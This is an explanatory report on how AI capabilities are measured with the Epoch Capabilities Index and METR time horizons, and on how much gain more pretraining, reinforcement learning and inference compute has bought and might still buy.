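A single test is useful only over a limited range. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, so nobody can use one test to compare GPT-2 with GPT-6 Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating how hard each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. Ho and colleagues assume that:

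score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) is the S-shaped function 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), which turns any number x into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep if the test's questions are all about equally hard and shallow if their difficulty varies.

The researchers fixed the capability scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this test, models with capabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 should score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The steps in capability are equal, but the gains in score shrink from 23 points to 7. The number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute on any single test therefore depends heavily on where the models start.

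The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as scores from other models link those tests. The published analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, excluding any model with three or fewer scores. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. This search didn't use release dates or training compute, so the index doesn't assume the trends that people use it to study.

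According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI rescales the scores for publication so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. One unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model that scores 150 isn't 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

The index reduces all of a model's abilities to a single number, yet on tests with more than 40 scores, that number and the test's difficulty together account for about 81% of the variation. Claude models do better than their index predicts on a programming test and worse on one that involves identifying places from photographs. The index is also biased towards mathematics and reasoning, as the tests are. Ho and colleagues checked whether companies were tuning models to popular tests, and found that models scored about three ECI points higher on tests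 that companies advertise than on ones they don't, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The table gives some of the record scores, mostly from a series that Epoch AI updated this summer. The last score is from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
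| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

GPT-4 scores 125.8 in another edition of the index, because adding new tests slightly shifts all the estimates. The 90% interval for its score runs from about 121 to 130, so a difference of a few tenths of a point doesn't matter.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the record score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8 before. Ho and colleagues found a similar increase on the original scale, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. However, their method for detecting accelerations isn't very reliable, as it found one in 38% of tests on simulated data that had none. Later scores make a false detection less likely, since the record has kept rising by at least 14 points a year.

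### How much of the rise came from compute

The table below shows the gain per OOM for two pairs of famous models, calculated by dividing the rise in ECI by the growth in compute, alongside better estimates. The compute figures come from Epoch AI for the famous models and from the six-operations rule for Meta's Llama models.

| Models compared | Growth in compute | Rise in ECI | Points per tenfold |
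|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.6x | 15.6 | 75 |
| GPT-4 and Grok 4 | 24x | 20.7 | 15 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 13x | 13.8 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 10x | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B | 51x | 13.6 | 8 |

The first row greatly overstates the effect of compute. Almost all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead came from nearly two years of better methods and data, but the figure is calculated as if the lead came from a 1.6-fold increase in compute. The second row has the same flaw and looks more reasonable only because compute grew more.

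Fitting a line through every model with known compute overstates the effect of compute, because later models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues got a slope about 30% higher when they pooled all models this way than when they fitted within Llama families. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in compute, or 15 points per tenfold increase, which is probably too high because it is also pooled.

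Comparisons within a Llama family avoid this bias. Llama 2 is the simplest case because its 7B and 70B versions were trained on the same two trillion tokens, so the larger one used ten times more compute and little else changed. The three Llama families give 8, 12 and 15 points per tenfold increase. The lowest figure is for the newest family, Llama 3.1, which could mean that returns are falling, but the uncertainty in each score is too large to tell. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of their low estimate for Llama 3.1 and couldn't explain it. Cunningham and colleagues judge the relationship to be close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute, which would mean that each tenfold increase keeps adding about the same number of points.

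Comparing models from different companies is a poor way to measure the effect of compute, even if the models came out at about the same time, because the companies' methods differ. Grok 3 used about 13 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, but scored nearly three points lower. Claude's score also benefited from its ability to reason at length before answering.

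Comparing models from different dates that used similar training compute shows how much improvement came from other factors. Ho and colleagues grouped models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of a reference level and tracked the best in each group. The median gain across groups was about 0.4 units a year, while their main statistical method gave 0.3. The overall record was rising by 0.55 units a year, so more than half of the progress would have happened without any growth in the final training run. This share is very rough because the individual groups ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. It also combines the effects of better algorithms, better data, distillation and longer reasoning.

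GPT-6 Astra is about 41 points ahead of GPT-4. If the forum guess of 1e27 FLOP is right, it had 1.7 OOMs more compute than GPT-4, which would account for 14 to 26 of those points at 8 to 15 points per OOM. At the same rates, a further thousandfold increase in physical compute, with no other improvements, would add 24 to 45 points. That might be anywhere from a little more than half of the gain since GPT-4 to about all of it. This assumes that a slope measured on Llama models still holds for far larger and more capable models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies has the data to check that.

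### Tests that filled up faster than forecast

Forecasts of individual test scores have often been much too low. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of the best score on MATH in June 2022. The median forecast was 12.7%. Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%.

A more recent example is FrontierMath, which Epoch AI built from original problems hard enough to remain a useful test after models had mastered earlier ones. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the tier's 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

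The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score on the remaining problems would have been only about 9%.

In August 2025, a writer for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He now writes that the test was already saturated in September 2026, about four years earlier than he expected, even though he was more optimistic about AI than most people.

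A forecast based on compute would have done worse. At the trend rate of fivefold a year, training compute grows about 6.5-fold, or 0.8 orders of magnitude, in 14 months. At Denain's rates of 12 to 17 points per tenfold increase, that would have added 10 to 14 points to the 5%, but the actual gain was more than 90 points.

The S-shaped curve explains part of the failure. New tests start at the flat bottom of the curve, where a large improvement in a model barely changes its score. Ho and colleagues warned that their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. If a test's problems are also similar in difficulty, the middle of the curve is steep, and the score can rise from near zero to near full marks in a year of ordinary progress. Developers have also worked especially hard on mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

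Forecasts of the index have been much more accurate. Ho and colleagues expected capability to keep rising by 0.55 units, or about 13 ECI points, a year. At that rate, the score would rise from GPT-5's 150 to about 164 by September 2026, three points below GPT-6 Astra's actual score of 167. They also tested the forecast someone would have made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend, and it was slightly too low as well. But the index is easier to predict partly because it is abstract. Someone who correctly forecast in 2025 that a model would score 167 still wouldn't have known that such a model would solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4.

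## What larger training runs, reinforcement learning and longer thinking have added since 2024

Since 2024, developers have scaled up the compute they use for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, where more compute lets a model reason for longer before it answers. Companies rarely increase just one of these, but for a few models they increased mostly one, which makes those models rough experiments on the effect of a tenfold increase in each kind.

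### Larger pretraining runs

By early 2025, many people felt that AI had improved less since GPT-4 than they had expected. Ege Erdil, who has argued that transformative AI is decades away, wrote for Epoch AI that this was mostly because training compute had barely grown. GPT-4 had used ten times as much compute as earlier models, but later models mostly stayed near GPT-4's level, so their gains came from better algorithms and data. ECI scores fit this account. GPT-4o, released 14 months after GPT-4, scored only 2.6 points higher.

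Erdil thought the lack of growth was weak evidence for some people's view that larger runs were no longer worthwhile. A similar lull had followed GPT-3. Algorithms improve so quickly that the same money buys a better model a year later, which gives companies a reason to wait between large runs. They also have to obtain the hardware, which can cost ten times as much as the run.

He then estimated that the next tenfold increase in compute would improve a model about as much as 17 months of algorithmic progress. This assumes his high-end figure, that algorithmic efficiency doubles every five months, so a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings. Another ten months of algorithmic progress would follow before the end of 2025, so he expected the year to bring more improvement than the whole period since GPT-4.

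Erdil's main evidence was Grok 3, the first model he knew of trained with well over 1e26 FLOP. It was only somewhat better than rivals trained with a tenth of the compute, which Erdil attributed to xAI's weaker algorithms. He thought it was fairer to compare Grok 3 with xAI's own Grok 2, which had used 10 to 15 times less compute, and he saw massive differences between the two. Epoch AI now scores Grok 2 at 130.8 and Grok 3 at 139.1 on the ECI, a gain of 7 to 8 points per tenfold increase in compute. That is at the bottom of the range of 8 to 15 points measured on Meta's Llama models. The true effect of compute was probably smaller still, because xAI was also catching up on algorithms.

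OpenAI tested a larger training run with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, describing the aim as "another 10x jump". No single cluster of chips was big enough, so OpenAI spread the training over several. Epoch AI estimates, with low precision, that the run was only three times the size of GPT-4's, but most people have judged the model as if the run were ten times the size. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for GPT-4o.

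GPT-4.5 was poorly received. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was a disaster from OpenAI's perspective.

GPT-4.5 scored better than its reputation suggests. It reached 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above the latest version of GPT-4o, which is almost exactly xAI's gain from Grok 2 to Grok 3. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow drew a trend line through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. That comparison favors GPT-4.5, though, because it starts from the original GPT-4, which was two years older.

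GPT-4.5 disappointed people largely because two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were already out and scored higher. GPT-4.5 did not reason at length before answering.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, accepts that prediction error probably fell as expected, but argues that this no longer brings the same practical gains. He imagines a model trained on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its error would keep falling as more rhymes were added, but it would not become more useful. He says GPT-4 and its contemporaries had already learned from most of the books ever written, so a few more years of online comments may add little.

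Ord also asks why OpenAI didn't turn GPT-4.5 into a reasoning model if the larger base was so valuable. The reason is probably that it would have been slow and expensive. A model has to generate an enormous number of attempts during RL, and each one takes longer with a bigger model. This disadvantage of size depends on the chips available, and it is little evidence of how much a large reasoning model could do.

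### Reinforcement learning from a low base

GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scored about 12 points higher, despite what was probably a smaller training run. Epoch AI attributes this to how little companies had been spending on post-training. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the post-training would have added $4 million, while tripling the pretraining would have added $400 million. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the post-training was at least as useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so a model costing $22 million could match one costing $202 million. It warns that the factor of ten is rough and varies between tests.

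Two pairs of models give a cleaner test because the models in each pair share their pretraining. DeepSeek's R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, the model it was made from. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of the RL at about $1 million, compared with about $6 million for V3's final training run. OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o's base model and gained about 14 points. At the rates measured on Llama models, DeepSeek would have needed three to seven times more pretraining to improve as much, and OpenAI between 8 and 55 times more. Both reasoning models also write far longer answers than the models they came from, so some of the compute is spent when they are used instead of during training.

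OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until its total training compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. OpenAI had reason to hurry, since Anthropic was ahead in coding and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

RL could not keep producing gains at so little extra cost. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it catches up in eight months, and tripling RL would then double the total training cost. According to 80,000 Hours, RL now accounts for most training compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, predicted that companies would return to larger pretraining runs once this happened.

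Erdil's forecast was fairly accurate, though partly for a different reason from the one he stressed. The record ECI score rose by about 12 points in the last ten months of 2025, after rising by about 16 in the nearly two years before. The total gain was smaller than he expected, but the pace was much faster than in the previous period. He had predicted that leading companies would train models with around 3e26 FLOP, with perhaps a hundredfold increase in RL. At OpenAI, the growth in RL seems to have produced most of the improvement.

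Researchers have since begun to measure how RL scales. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that a model's success rate follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows. The curve's parameters are the success rate at which it levels off, the compute needed to reach the midpoint, and an exponent for how efficiently compute produces gains. Curves fitted to the early part of a training run closely predicted the rest. As in pretraining, some methods that looked better in small runs turned out worse when their results were extrapolated to large ones.

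At the levelling-off point, more compute stops helping with a given method and set of problems. Developers can raise that point by changing the method or the problems, or by starting from a better model. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that, among models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters trained on mathematics, larger ones learned more from the same amount of RL compute. Larger pretraining runs should therefore make later RL more productive, at least in mathematics.

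### Ord's exchange rates

In October 2025, Ord argued that RL had improved models with little compute only because it started from almost nothing, and that further improvements from it would take a great deal of compute. He relied mainly on charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1 and o3, which show accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, rising with compute. OpenAI removed the compute figures from the o1 charts, but the spacing indicates that each chart covers about a 100-fold increase in compute.

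On the o1 charts, 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The o3 chart shows a similar result on another version of the exam, where 10,000 times more RL compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

RL therefore needs twice as many OOMs as inference for the same gain. To bring pretraining into the comparison, Ord used two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. 80,000 Hours gives a similar rate, with 1,000 times more training worth 100,000 times more inference. Ord's figures, with the tenfold column worked out from the same ratios, are:

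| Kind of compute | Increase worth 10 times more pretraining | Increase worth 100 times more pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | about 30 times | 1,000 times |
| RL | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

By this estimate, matching the gain from one GPT generation to the next, which usually takes a hundred times more training compute, would take a million times more RL compute. Ord thinks RL is inefficient because it gives the model so little information to learn from. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

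Companies could afford large increases in RL compute while RL was a tiny share of training cost. In Ord's illustrative figures, RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. A chart at the launch of Grok 4 showed RL compute about equal to pretraining compute. Ord estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold, while total training cost had at most doubled.

The next increases in RL compute are much more expensive. If pretraining and RL each cost 1 unit, ten times more RL raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord wrote that another millionfold increase in RL would need "1,000,000x the total training cost". The correct figure is about half a million times, since RL is only half the starting total, but nobody could pay for either. Ord calculated that a millionfold increase from Grok 4 would take as much electricity as the world produces in five years.

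Ord concluded that RL might have one more cheap tenfold increase left, and that companies would then have to rely mostly on inference. Unlike training, inference has a cost for every answer, which the customer pays. In one early comparison, a reasoning model gained most of its advantage by thinking for about 30 times as long. Ord later said he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027, with perhaps a little slowing in 2026.

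His exchange rate fits the index surprisingly well given so little data. By his figures, ten times more RL is worth about 2.2 times more pretraining, which at the Llama rates should add 3 to 5 ECI points. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and it scored 4.4 points higher. Ord thinks GPT-5 had roughly another ten times as much, and it scored 2.9 points above o3. Both models probably had other improvements too, so RL alone may have added less.

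### Where the exchange rates may mislead

A forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI will automate coding, objected that no fixed rate can convert training compute into inference compute. In the group's model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. By Ord's rates, the older model could make up the difference with a million times more inference compute if the gain came from pretraining, but with only 100 times more if it came from RL.

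In METR's results, the advantage of a better model over longer thinking grows as tasks get harder. GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take a person about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can do tasks that take a person more than two hours. GPT-5 may be slightly more expensive on ten-minute tasks, but no practical amount of extra thinking lets GPT-4o catch up on two-hour tasks.

This is a good reason not to treat inference as a substitute for training, but a weaker answer to Ord's point about cost. Nobody had trained GPT-4o to use long chains of reasoning, and Ord agrees that teaching models to do so is RL's main achievement. The four orders of magnitude also include better algorithms and data, so we can't infer from them how much the next tenfold increase in RL alone would improve models.

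The same forecaster gave a second piece of evidence that longer thinking explains only part of recent gains. At the high end of a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 needed about a fifth of the tokens that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had needed two months earlier, and each token cost at most 1.7 times as much. Abilities that are very expensive when they first appear also tend to become cheap quickly, so inference costs may not keep them out of use for long.

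According to 80,000 Hours, a company can also train new models on what its existing models produce. For example, it might ask a model to solve 100,000 mathematics problems, keep only the correct solutions and train the next model on them. These solutions are better training material than most web text because they include every step of the reasoning and have been checked. The next model can then solve harder problems and produce better solutions. A company can also let a model think for a very long time, then train its successor to give the same answer immediately. DeepMind's AlphaZero used essentially this method to become superhuman at Go within days.

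If this works well, Ord's accounting is too pessimistic, because the developer runs the long reasoning only once and every later model benefits. Some of the gain would then look like the result of better data rather than more compute.

How much reinforcement learning (RL) improves a model depends on the subject. A computer can check a proof or a program, but it can't easily check a business strategy. AI models can grade such work, though, because judging a plan is easier than devising one. Skills learned in mathematics also partly carry over to other subjects. 80,000 Hours expects RL to keep working in these harder-to-check subjects, but to need more time and compute.

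So far, the slowdown has not come. The ECI record rose from about 150 when Ord published his argument to 167 in September 2026, at least as fast as before. Ord expected most of the slowing to come later, so this doesn't refute him, but it does suggest that companies had more ways to improve models than his exchange rates accounted for, possibly including larger pretraining runs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

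Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Many people took the model as proof that larger pretraining runs still improve capabilities.

Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. The scores had risen in a straight line until Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the launch, gives scores of about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later, both read from Anthropic's graph. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months.

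The size of the acceleration depends heavily on which model starts the new trend. If it starts with Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it starts with Opus 4.6, progress sped up from 15.7 to 67.4, but that rate comes from two models released two months apart and would have been far lower if Anthropic had waited until the summer to release the second. Mythos Preview's distance above the old trend line is less sensitive to timing. Anthropic later put that distance at 5.8 points, or about five months of progress at the earlier rate. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back near the line.

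80,000 Hours calls a significantly larger pretraining run the leading explanation for Mythos's gain. Leaked information described a new tier of models above Opus, and Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was among those who guessed that its training used 1e27 FLOP, and he based his guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. A larger model would also explain why Opus 4.7 fell back to the trend, since a general improvement in Anthropic's methods should have helped that model too. If Mythos used five times as much compute as Opus 4.6, the Llama rates would predict a gain of 6 to 10 points, which is close to the actual gain.

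That match is weaker than it looks, because price is a poor guide to training compute. Anthropic instead attributes the improvement to specific advances by its researchers, made without meaningful help from AI. It has not published the details, so the advances could be in pretraining, RL or something else. To the extent that new methods caused the jump, we can't use it to estimate the gains from more compute.

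Other signs suggest that Mythos was close to the industry trend. Anthropic had been slightly behind OpenAI on the public ECI. When the two companies released models on the same day in February 2026, Anthropic's scored a point lower, so part of the jump could be Anthropic catching up. If Mythos's score of 161 were comparable with public scores, it would be only about two points above a line that starts at GPT-5 and rises 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 161.7 later the same month. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result for Mythos, although *Over eight months of progress in two* reports suspected errors in his conversion.

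Mythos was further ahead in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building attacks that exploit software flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. The alarm over the model was mostly about these skills, and that focus may have made its general improvement seem larger than it was.

Without a training compute figure for either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how many points each tenfold increase in training compute added. Even Greenblatt's guess would put Mythos roughly on the long-run trend for the largest training runs. Mythos suggests that larger pretraining runs still help, but we can't infer from it whether the return has risen or fallen.

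### What one more order of magnitude might buy

The estimates below are for a reasoning model similar to today's. The range for pretraining comes from the Llama families and from Grok 2 and Grok 3. The ranges for inference and RL are based on the pretraining range and Ord's exchange rates, under which ten times more inference is worth about 4.6 times more pretraining, and ten times more RL is worth about 2.2 times more pretraining.

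| Ten times more | Rough gain in ECI points | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 to 15 | ten times the pretraining bill, and usually a model that costs more to run |
| RL | 2 to 5 | 5.5 times the training bill if RL and pretraining start equal, and more if RL is already larger |
| Inference | 5 to 10, on tasks within the model's reach | ten times the cost of each answer |

The figure for RL is the least certain, because Ord's rates come mostly from competition mathematics at one company and better RL methods would change them. The jump of 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 was a one-off gain from teaching models to reason at all. Another such jump could come if developers find a new kind of training that starts from a low base, such as teaching agents to carry out long projects or work in teams.

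Extra compute again looks more useful for pretraining than for RL, now that RL also needs a lot of it, and the two probably work best together. Making both ten times larger would add between 9 and 20 points, or more if larger models keep learning faster from RL. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record rises by about 20 points in that time, so larger training runs alone might sustain that pace or might deliver less than half of it.

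## How compute growth relates to the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon is easier to relate to real work than an ECI score, because it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. If we knew how much longer the horizon gets with each tenfold increase in training compute, we could turn a forecast of compute into a forecast of the projects AI could take on.

### How METR measures a time horizon

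Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR hires people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then makes about six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log of horizon − log of task length))

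Here σ is the same S-shaped function that the ECI uses. When a task is exactly as long as the model's 50% time horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which the curve gives an 80% chance. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures the forum user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*. The curve through those two points gives GPT-5 about a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

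The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon may also be much more likely to complete some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

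The people METR hires also start with no background on the task, like new employees, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a computer can check, which is much less true of most jobs.

### The series up to Claude Mythos Preview

The first five estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

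| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
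| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long. The first five rows predate the correction.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. Once a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, few remain to show the length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The interval for Opus 4.6 already runs from less than one to more than eight working days.

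The trend is faster when measured from a later year. Over the whole series since 2019, the horizon doubled every 196 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, and since 2024 every 89 days. Those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR switched to the larger set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. With the original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, which is still shorter than the long-run trend, but by less than with the larger set.

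Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

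Models passed through the easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and didn't slow down afterwards, so that stretch doesn't seem to explain the acceleration. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew twelvefold in a year, doubling about every 100 days. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. This was deliberately above the long-run trend, which pointed to somewhat less than 20. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few weeks later, she decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

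METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents the updated measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful. A forecast based on the earlier series therefore mostly covers work that a computer can check.

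### A model that links the horizon to compute

Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially since 2019. This doesn't by itself show that compute growth caused time horizons to grow, because many other things grew over the same years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a small model of how compute could cause this growth, and used it to project time horizons if compute grew more slowly.

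The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. The second equation describes how A improves, and economists use the same form to model research in general:

change in A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ controls how much it helps to run more experiments. β is positive, so each improvement makes the next percentage gain harder to find.

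Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, A speeds up or slows down until the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. From then on:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A would get halfway to this steady state within months, because compute is growing so quickly. They then combine the two equations:

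growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E)

The new term γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. If compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same, the horizon lengthens by γ%.

Finally, suppose a company always splits its research and development (R&D) compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and the equation becomes:

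growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R&D compute

If R&D compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. F is then a power law, Y = k × (A × C)^γ, where k is a constant. The horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too. Better algorithms don't offset this slowdown, because in this model they come from experimental compute and improve more slowly when it does.

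From 2018 to 2025, each tenfold increase in OpenAI's R&D compute came with roughly a tenfold increase in the length of tasks its best model could complete.

Leaving out researchers is a large simplification, so the paper also includes a version in which progress on algorithms depends on both staff and compute. It uses an earlier estimate that staff have about twice as much weight as compute at OpenAI, where staff numbers were growing 1.6-fold a year. In this version, halving compute growth would cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff was growing slowly compared with compute, and larger training runs still raise the horizon directly.

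### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that use the same algorithms should lie on a straight line when you plot the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute. Models with better algorithms should lie on a higher line with the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each have models of several sizes trained in much the same way.

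They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from scores on existing tests. The method came from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which applied it to areas such as self-driving and computer use. This gave 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute.

They then fitted one slope to all 30, giving each combination of model family and test its own starting level. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for those levels (an R-squared of 0.906). An R-squared of 1 would mean that every group lay on an exactly straight line and that all the lines were parallel.

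The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Developers of the models in METR's series probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to estimate each model's loss, then calculated the least compute needed to reach that loss with an ideal balance of parameters and data. R-squared rose to 0.949, and their estimate of γ is about 0.454.

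The test supports the power law but provides little evidence about the rest of the model. The paper notes that other theories could also predict parallel straight lines. The test also can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, because the algorithms within each family are fixed by design.

### What ten to a thousand times more compute would add

With algorithms fixed, the horizon grows in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454. Ten times more compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long, a hundred times more makes it about 8 times as long, and a thousand times more makes it about 23 times as long. Doubling the horizon through training compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute.

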